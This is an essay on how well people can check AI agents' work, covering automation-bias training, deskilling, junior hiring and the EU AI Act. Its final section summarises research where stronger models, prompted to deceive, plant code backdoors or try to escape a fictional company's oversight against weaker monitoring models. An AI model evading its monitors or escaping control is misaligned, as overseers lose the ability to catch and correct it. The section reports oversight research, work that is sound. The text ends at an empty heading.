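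A gain of 20 points from five minutes of training is impressive, but these percentages measure only how many fakes people caught. Someone who has just learned to look for odd hair may also start to see it in photographs of real people. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing a real and an artificial face side by side and asking which is fake, because even a suspicious person can choose only one.

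Any lesson about a system's weaknesses can go out of date when the developer improves the system, or even when the task changes slightly. While designing a test, Peh and colleagues found that on one question their AI model left a particular fault in its work in nine runs out of ten. After they added six facts to the background material, which didn't change what a person had to do, the rate fell to four in ten. People trained on the original version would have been looking for a fault that was usually no longer there.

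### Practice with deliberate errors

Telling people that a system can fail may have much less effect than letting them see it fail. In a small 2008 experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could fail by raising no alarm or by giving the wrong diagnosis.

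All the students spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand. In a second session, they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it might fail. For half the students, the aid did not report two faults out of ten during practice, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The others practised with an aid that worked perfectly. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid worked for the first nine faults, did not report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages for the 23 students who followed the instructions.

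| | Practised with silent failures | Only warned about them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first silent fault | 2 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Missed the second silent fault | 2 of 11 | 2 of 9 |
| Requests for information per minute while all seemed well | 19 | 14 |

The warning alone did very little, since eight out of ten students missed the first fault that the aid failed to report. By the second such fault, students without the practice had caught up with those who had it. They apparently learned as much from a single failure during the real run as the others had learned from the training. The practice helped by letting students learn this before a mistake mattered.

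That advantage may be greater for people who check AI agents. In the spacecraft simulation, a missed fault pushed the readings to extreme levels, so students had a good chance of finding out they had missed it. A checker who approves a report with a silent defect gets no such feedback and may go on missing the same kind of error for years. Planted errors can provide that feedback.

The benefit of practice was also very specific to the kind of failure practised. Seventy-four percent of the students accepted the false diagnosis of the fourteenth fault, with almost no difference between the groups. Practising with silent failures had taught them to watch for faults when the aid reported nothing, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse. Students who had met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly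 but were no more attentive when the aid reported nothing. A training course for people who supervise agents would therefore need examples of each important kind of failure, and agents can fail in many ways.

With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain. The final test came on the same day as the practice, so we don't know whether the effect would have lasted a month. Students with the practice caught more faults the first time they needed to, but Bahner and colleagues did not report how often students declared a fault when there was none. These students also requested more information, which shows that the extra vigilance took work. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people used a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures influenced how people later used the aid more than length of use did. One dramatic failure might therefore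 make people too wary of a system that is usually right.

Airports test screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that it was a test; if not, it shows the screener what they missed. Managers get a hit rate for each screener, and screeners get regular feedback, which they would almost never get from real bombs.

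Laboratory experiments suggest that the extra targets make people more willing to report one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to response bias. When targets were rare, people could still tell a target from clutter about as well, but they were less willing to report one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made them more willing again, and this lasted through a stretch with few targets and no feedback.

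So this kind of practice made people more suspicious but not more discerning. It was still useful, because they had not been suspicious enough. It also causes more false alarms, which is acceptable at an airport, where opening a bag takes a few minutes and missing a bomb would be a catastrophe. The same change might not be worth it for someone reviewing routine code.

Reading items with planted errors takes up some of a checker's time. If 4% of the 400 items a checker reads each day are plants, only 384 are real. A checker who caught 70% of errors without plants would then have to catch about 73% to find as many real errors as before, ignoring any time spent on feedback. That increase should be easy to reach if the plants keep people alert. But the programmers in the silent-defect study seemed to lose their extra vigilance after a single correct task, so an employer would have to measure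 how often plants need to appear.

### Knowing the subject

A person who knows the subject can recognise a wrong answer without knowing anything about the AI that produced it. In the silent-defect study, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of hidden defects that beginners did. Raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments also seemed to improve with practice. But neither study randomly assigned people to learn the subject, so the better checkers may have been more able or more motivated from the start.

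Experts accept bad advice too, as the trial with faulty ChatGPT recommendations showed. The spacecraft experiment suggests that one reason is incomplete checking. When checking the aid's earlier diagnoses, students who went on to reject the false diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. More knowledge would have done little for students who didn't look at the readings they needed. But a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. They may not have understood what they saw, and expertise should help with that.

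Every student had the same four hours of manual practice, so the experiment can't show how much the practice contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give a randomly chosen group of participants a course in the subject, then have all participants check AI output with planted errors. This would be slow and expensive, because people take months or years to become experts. A short lesson on one system's faults is much easier to study, which may be one reason researchers know more about it.

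### The West Point comparison

Military education combines subject knowledge, practice under pressure and, increasingly, teaching about AI. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training people who use or approve military AI, to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public, from nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

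Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where people could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for several differences between the groups, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

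Selection could explain much of that gap. West Point chooses its students carefully, and the cadets who took part were the 45% who accepted an invitation. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images are a crude measure of ability. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Without a comparison group of similar cadets who lacked the training, nobody can say how much difference it made, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it was the cause.

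Their own analysis gives little support to AI literacy as the explanation. Cadets scored much higher on an index of knowledge and experience of AI, but once the researchers accounted for group, the index did not predict whether a person would follow wrong advice. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A very short AI course might leave people similarly overconfident.

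The rejection rates that Kahn and colleagues report can't show whether the cadets were just more stubborn than the public. Cadets and the public rejected right advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, which would suggest that they were about equally stubborn. But the measure seems to count anyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, including people who had already given the right answer and so weren't rejecting anything. With 702 people, five easier images each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 1,560 rounds of AI advice in total. The analysis has 1,592, so it apparently includes rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

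People's responses to information about the adviser are better evidence of discernment. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public made almost no distinction, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the experiment, these descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to them couldn't improve anyone's score. At work, though, a system's test record should be a useful guide to the quality of its advice.

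### How to test a checker

Peh and colleagues' proposed test addresses the problem of suspicion by giving candidates an AI draft that contains both planted errors and statements that are true but surprising. To pass, candidates must both correct the errors and leave the true statements alone.

The invented results below show why. A person checks a draft with 4 errors and 16 sound statements, first without training and then after one of two courses. Peh and colleagues add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates, because a perfect score on so few items would otherwise make d′ infinite.

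| | Errors caught | Sound statements changed | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| After course A | 3 of 4 | 3 of 16 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| After course B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 16 | 1.88 | 0.41 |

A lower response bias means the person is more willing to object. The two courses did equally well on hits, but the false alarms show that course A only made the person more suspicious, while course B improved their judgement. With only four errors, one lucky guess could change the result, so a real test would need many drafts.

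How suspicious should a good checker be? Signal detection theory has a formula for this too:

evidence needed to object = (sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of mishandling a sound item ÷ cost of mishandling a faulty one).

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the item were faulty than if it were sound. Suppose a false alarm costs $20 and a missed error $2,000. If 5% of items are faulty, the threshold is 19 × 0.01, or 0.19, so the checker should object even when the evidence fairly strongly suggests the work is sound. If only 1% are faulty, the threshold is 0.99, and the checker should object only when the evidence is about even or points to a fault. If a fifth of practice items were faulty, the threshold would be 0.04, and people who applied it to their ordinary work would raise far too many objections.

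A candidate might also get an AI to take the test. In trial runs, Peh and colleagues' model corrected every planted error in 15 attempts out of 15 when it had the source documents as well as the draft. If *c* is the chance of passing by simply sending in the AI's work, then

chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × chance that the person has the skill.

When c is 0.5, someone with no skill passes half the time, and a test needs about three times as many questions to measure people with the same precision. Peh and colleagues respond by switching the AI off for some questions, including questions about the work the candidate has just submitted. Their finding also matters for employers who plant errors, because a person who catches an error that a current model can catch has not shown that they can add anything to the model. It would be more useful to plant errors that AI reviewers tend to miss, such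 as a breach of a company's unwritten rule.

Peh and colleagues first tried to plant errors by instructing their model to state falsehoods, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed that errors were being planted. They now use ordinary software to insert the errors after the model has written its draft. The errors are either claims that the source doesn't support or omissions of something important, both of which are common in AI summaries.

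The test supplies all the facts a candidate needs, so a good score wouldn't qualify anyone to check medical advice or bridge designs. It also records time but doesn't count it towards the score, because that would reward people who submit the AI's work unread. An employer interested in verification capacity would want to see both time and accuracy. So far the evidence for the test comes from simulated candidates. Peh and colleagues say that studies still to be done include comparing test results with supervisors' judgements of real work.

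### What the EU AI Act requires

European law now sets a weaker requirement for the results of AI training than it did at the start of 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act used to oblige companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", as quoted in *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the German education platform KI-Campus, explains that companies no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a particular level of competence.

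Articles 14 and 26 set stricter rules for high-risk systems, but these rules do not apply yet, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments. The guide lists no change to the wording of either article.

| Article | Who has to comply | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
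| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Same dates as Article 14 |

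None of these articles specifies training hours, a syllabus or a pass mark. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should meet the requirement for competent overseers or how anyone will enforce it.

The experiments give little reason to expect that a general course will teach overseers to resist automation bias. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of this bias, but knowing that the aid might fail did little to help the students in the spacecraft experiment, and the doctors' course did not fully protect them from faulty advice. Practice with deliberate failures has better support, at least for failures like those practiced, but that evidence comes from students in a simulator, not from people who oversee hiring or credit decisions.

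A company could test whether a course helps by planting errors in the work its overseers check before the course, just after it and again a few months later. Each time, it would report how many errors they caught and how often they flagged correct work. The law doesn't require this test, but it could come to be expected if it is included in the technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules. Those standards were not ready, which was one official reason for postponing the rules.

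## Does relying on AI wear away the skill that checking needs?

Training can add to a checker's skill, but most experts learned their subject by working in it. If agents take over that work, the supply of able checkers could shrink, because experts may lose skills they no longer use and beginners may never gain them. Mitchell and colleagues believe experts are already losing skills, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge had made the same argument about plant operators.

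*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the skill people already have (the "stock") from the building of new skill ("formation"). AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with people using skills they already had, but the records don't show what those people could do without AI. Experiments do measure that, but mostly in students and novices, and with at most about a thousand participants.

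### The Missing Junior Loop

Junior lawyers learn by drafting. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) describes how a junior writes a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the junior revises it. If an agent writes the draft instead, the firm still gets its memorandum and the senior still corrects it, but no junior learns from the corrections. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Each firm saves a junior's wages now, but the resulting shortage of senior lawyers appears years later.

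The simple formula for expertise given earlier counted only practice. The full version also includes formal education:

new expertise = learning rate × education^γ × practice^(1 − γ).

The exponent γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and is higher for skills that depend more on theory. If γ is 0.5, halving practice cuts the flow of new expertise by 29%, and doubling education would make up for it. If γ is 0.25, halving practice cuts the flow by about 41%, and education would have to increase eightfold. Catalini, Hui and Wu write that for many important tasks no amount of education can fully replace practice. In their equation, that is strictly true only when practice stops altogether. They assert that γ is well below 1 for many such tasks, but they don't measure it.

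They also describe the codifier's curse discussed earlier, in which experts' corrections help train their replacements. Experts as a group might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, especially about the unusual cases that make them valuable. But each expert still gains by accepting a fee to share it, because otherwise someone with similar experience will.

This argument is weaker where new kinds of unusual cases keep appearing, or where only one company knows the rule. The two claims also partly offset each other, because a shortage of experts would matter less if agents had already learned what the experts knew. The danger is greatest if expertise disappears before agents can reliably replace it.

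### Losing skill through disuse

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced the software in late 2021 and from then on switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination.

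The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so its before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, though adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months.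 They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software to mark something.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call a longer-term version of this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend to other things. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may have mainly missed less dangerous growths. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

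A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

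| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors appeared to keep some of their gain, mostly because those with higher detection rates did more of the final examinations. Once the analysis accounted for who did each examination, there was almost no change from the first phase to the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study's estimated fall of 31% is outside that range.

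Both results may still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline confined to small growths. And because everyone went through the phases in the same order, ordinary improvement over time could have hidden some loss of skill.

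*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Even a temporary loss of skill would matter for a person supervising agents, because that person normally uses AI every day. Neither colonoscopy study tested how often doctors caught a growth that the software had missed, which would be the closest equivalent to catching an agent's silent defect.

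Research on airline pilots suggests that relying on automation puts mental skills at more risk than manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Checking an agent's work is much more like these mental tasks than like steering.

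### Learning with an AI assistant

Evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can randomly decide who gets AI help. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Most had coded for at least seven years, so they were beginners only at Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half were allowed a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

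Programmers who had used AI scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill that a checker most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

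Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
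| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the third row suggests that people may not learn to check work by having AI check it for them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gap would last. Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged them from stopping to learn.

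Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite when students had a fixed amount of time and learning was the goal. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

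About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, mostly to have concepts explained. They spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. The few who had AI write for them submitted better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This comparison again depends on students' own choices, and the tests measured knowledge of a subject rather than the ability to find mistakes.

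A trial that varied the AI assistant itself gives better evidence that the type of help matters. Fan describes the trial, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with about a thousand school pupils studying mathematics. Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam. Practice scores rose in both groups, so an employer who looks only at assisted work could miss the kind of harm that ordinary GPT-4 caused.

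In other studies, too, good assisted work is a poor guide to what someone has learned. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students using AI finished one task in about half the time but scored lower on quizzes about the work, both immediately afterward and later. At the later quiz, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of students who had worked without AI. However, recalling a line differs from being able to judge it, and people naturally remember what they have typed.

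In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which could explain the difference.

People who already have some skill may learn more from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of juniors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. Those contests select people who have learned well, so their elite status may not be what protected them. But if the pattern holds at work, agents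 would widen the gap between people who can check their output and people who can't.

People may not need some of the knowledge they lose by relying on AI. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant as they put more trust in AI. A person who checks software through specifications and tests may need to know less about how the code works, but someone still has to notice when a requirement is missing.

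Developers can also be familiar with code they didn't write. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes developers who had written the critical code themselves and went straight to the right file when they needed it. Two others had typed almost none of their code but were just as fast, because their team's instructions made the agent use structures they already knew. They had presumably learned those structures before, and a newcomer would not have that advantage. One developer recalled a code review in which they couldn't explain why AI-written code was structured the way it was.

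### Are beginners losing their jobs?

The people in these experiments had work to learn from. The Missing Junior Loop would be a bigger problem if firms also stopped hiring beginners, and Catalini, Hui and Wu cite evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that this has begun.

In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to their peers in less exposed occupations. The researchers revised the figure to 16% that November. Employment of older workers in those highly exposed occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

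Fan also cites a study by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, which found that junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI. That fits the theory, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

The decline may have other causes. American interest rates rose sharply from 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive for firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm at the same time, which rules out shocks that hit the whole firm equally. But a firm that cuts back on software projects may stop hiring junior programmers and keep its senior ones, with or without AI, and the comparison would not fully remove that effect.

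Evidence from Denmark is less alarming. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records, and reported in 2025 that AI chatbots had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours. Averages across all workers could still hide a loss of openings for beginners. Both studies mostly cover a period before agents could finish long tasks by themselves, so neither is a good guide to how agents affect junior jobs now.

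Even a large fall in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose people take ten years to become expert enough to check the work, then stay in the profession for another thirty. If 13% fewer people enter each year from now on, the number of experts will not change for ten years, and it will take forty to fall by the full 13%. A government that waited for a visible shortage would act too late, because replacements would take another ten years to train.

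Employment figures also don't measure whether employed juniors are learning. A firm could hire as many juniors as ever but have them approve agents' drafts all day, or hire fewer and teach them better.

### Can simulated practice replace the missing work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu's main remedy is practice on artificial cases, which would let people learn without doing work that an agent can do more cheaply. In their model,

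useful practice = ordinary practice + (fidelity × simulated practice),

where fidelity runs from 0, for a simulator that teaches nothing useful, to 1, for one that is as good as the job. In the earlier example, agents took 4 of a worker's 8 units of practice a year, and 4 units in a simulator replaced them. That assumed perfect fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.5, the worker would need 8 units, as much practice as the whole job used to supply, and somebody would have to pay for the time.

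Aviation researchers measure something very similar, the transfer effectiveness ratio:

hours of real training saved ÷ hours spent in the simulator.

If trainee pilots normally need 50 hours in an aircraft to reach a standard, and 10 hours in a simulator reduce that to 44, the ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours is 0.6. The simulator is worth using if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as an hour in the air.

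Skills learned in a flight simulator transfer to real flying. In a 1992 review of experiments, Robert Hays and colleagues found that jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in aircraft. Simulator motion seemed to add little, so a simulator can leave out much of the physical experience as long as it reproduces the information and decisions that the skill depends on.

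In 2002, Neal Seymour and colleagues tested whether practice on a virtual-reality simulator improved trainee surgeons' performance on real patients. They randomly assigned 16 trainees to ordinary training with or without the simulator, and the simulator group practised until they matched experts' scores. All the trainees then took part in gallbladder operations, and assessors who didn't know who had used the simulator counted errors on video. The simulator group averaged 1.2 errors, compared with 7.4 for the others, and separated the gallbladder 29% faster. The study was small, and the simulator exercised much the same hand movements as the operation.

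A simulator for people who check agents would need realistic traces and source documents, and wrong work that looks as finished as the correct work around it. It would also need the kinds of mistakes current agents make, since practice with planted errors seems to help people catch mainly the kinds of error they practised on. The greatest advantage over ordinary work could be quick feedback. An investor may wait two years to learn whether approving an agent's recommendation was a mistake, but a trainee could judge twenty old recommendations in a day and see at once how each turned out.

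AI can also run the practice. Fan describes a 2026 trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect. The learners did the difficult part themselves and the AI commented on it, as a senior lawyer does with a junior's draft.

None of these learning trials, as Fan or the original papers describe them, measured whether people became better at finding errors in an AI system's output. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but they tested the effect of AI help with work, not of simulated practice. The case for training checkers on simulators therefore rests on an analogy with pilots and surgeons, who usually discover their mistakes much sooner than checkers do.

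People can also keep in practice by switching the AI off for some of their real work, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for colonoscopy. This makes the practice realistic but reduces output. If AI triples what a person can produce in a day, working without it one day in a five-day week cuts the week's output from 15 units to 13, or by about 13%. As AI gets faster, the loss approaches 20%, equivalent to losing the whole day. Beginners might need far more than one day a week without AI.

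Simulators may also be subject to the codifier's curse. A good simulator needs many realistic cases and a reliable way to score the answers, and developers need both to train an agent. The skills that are easiest to teach in a simulator may therefore be the ones that agents learn next. Catalini, Hui and Wu want simulated practice to concentrate on the cases that are hardest to measure, but that is where trainers are least able to tell learners whether their answers were right.

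## How far can stronger checkers keep pace as agents improve?

A better interface or a good training course gives a one-time increase in people's capacity to check agents' work, but agents keep improving. Whether oversight keeps up depends on how fast that capacity grows compared with the amount of work that needs checking.

### How fast agents are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates agents by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent can complete about half the time. In METR's original plot the horizon doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*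 (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the figure.

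Neither measure counts the work that people have to check. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, code changes roughly tripled in at most 27 months, doubling about every 16 months. Better agents may make fewer errors, but their work still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

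If agents' work grows at a steady rate, a one-off gain in verification capacity keeps checkers level for a limited time:

time bought = doubling time of agents' work × log₂(new capacity ÷ old capacity).

| Gain in verification capacity | Work doubles every 4 months | Work doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 days | 5 weeks |
| Twofold | 4 months | 16 months |
| Tenfold | 13 months | 4.4 years |

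The 5% row roughly matches what people saved with the new interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study. To keep up permanently, checkers would need to double their capacity every time the work doubled. A proof checker can come close, because its speed grows with computing power.

### A weaker overseer against a stronger system

Agents may also become better than their checkers at the task itself, and good enough to mislead them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between a Guard and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape the Guard's oversight. Both have Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and

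chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in both roles and compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They modelled skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to understand it, then rising in a straight line, then levelling off once extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

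| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve; debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify a secret killer among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
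| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve; Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard has to oversee a Houdini 800 points above it in a game that favours Guards, so that a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini ten times out of eleven. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives:

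| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Beyond about four steps, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game gave the Guard no advantage, a single step would be best, with only a 1% chance of success.

The success rates for the four games are forecasts made by extending fitted lines. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

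Every player was a language model, so human checkers might do better or worse than these forecasts. Nobody knows where a person belongs on the general scale, and someone may far outperform a model on one task but do much worse on another. Engels and colleagues note that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. They also prompted the Houdinis to deceive, whereas much of a checker's work is finding honest mistakes.

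Another difference is that the Guards in these games improved because newer models took over the role, whereas a person does not improve when a company releases a new model. If a checker's ability stays the same, how its chances change depends on the slope of the Houdini's line. That line is nearly flat in Debate and Wargames, so stronger opponents would hardly reduce a person's chances, but it is steep in Backdoor Code, where the person would fall behind.

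### How much information a person can handle

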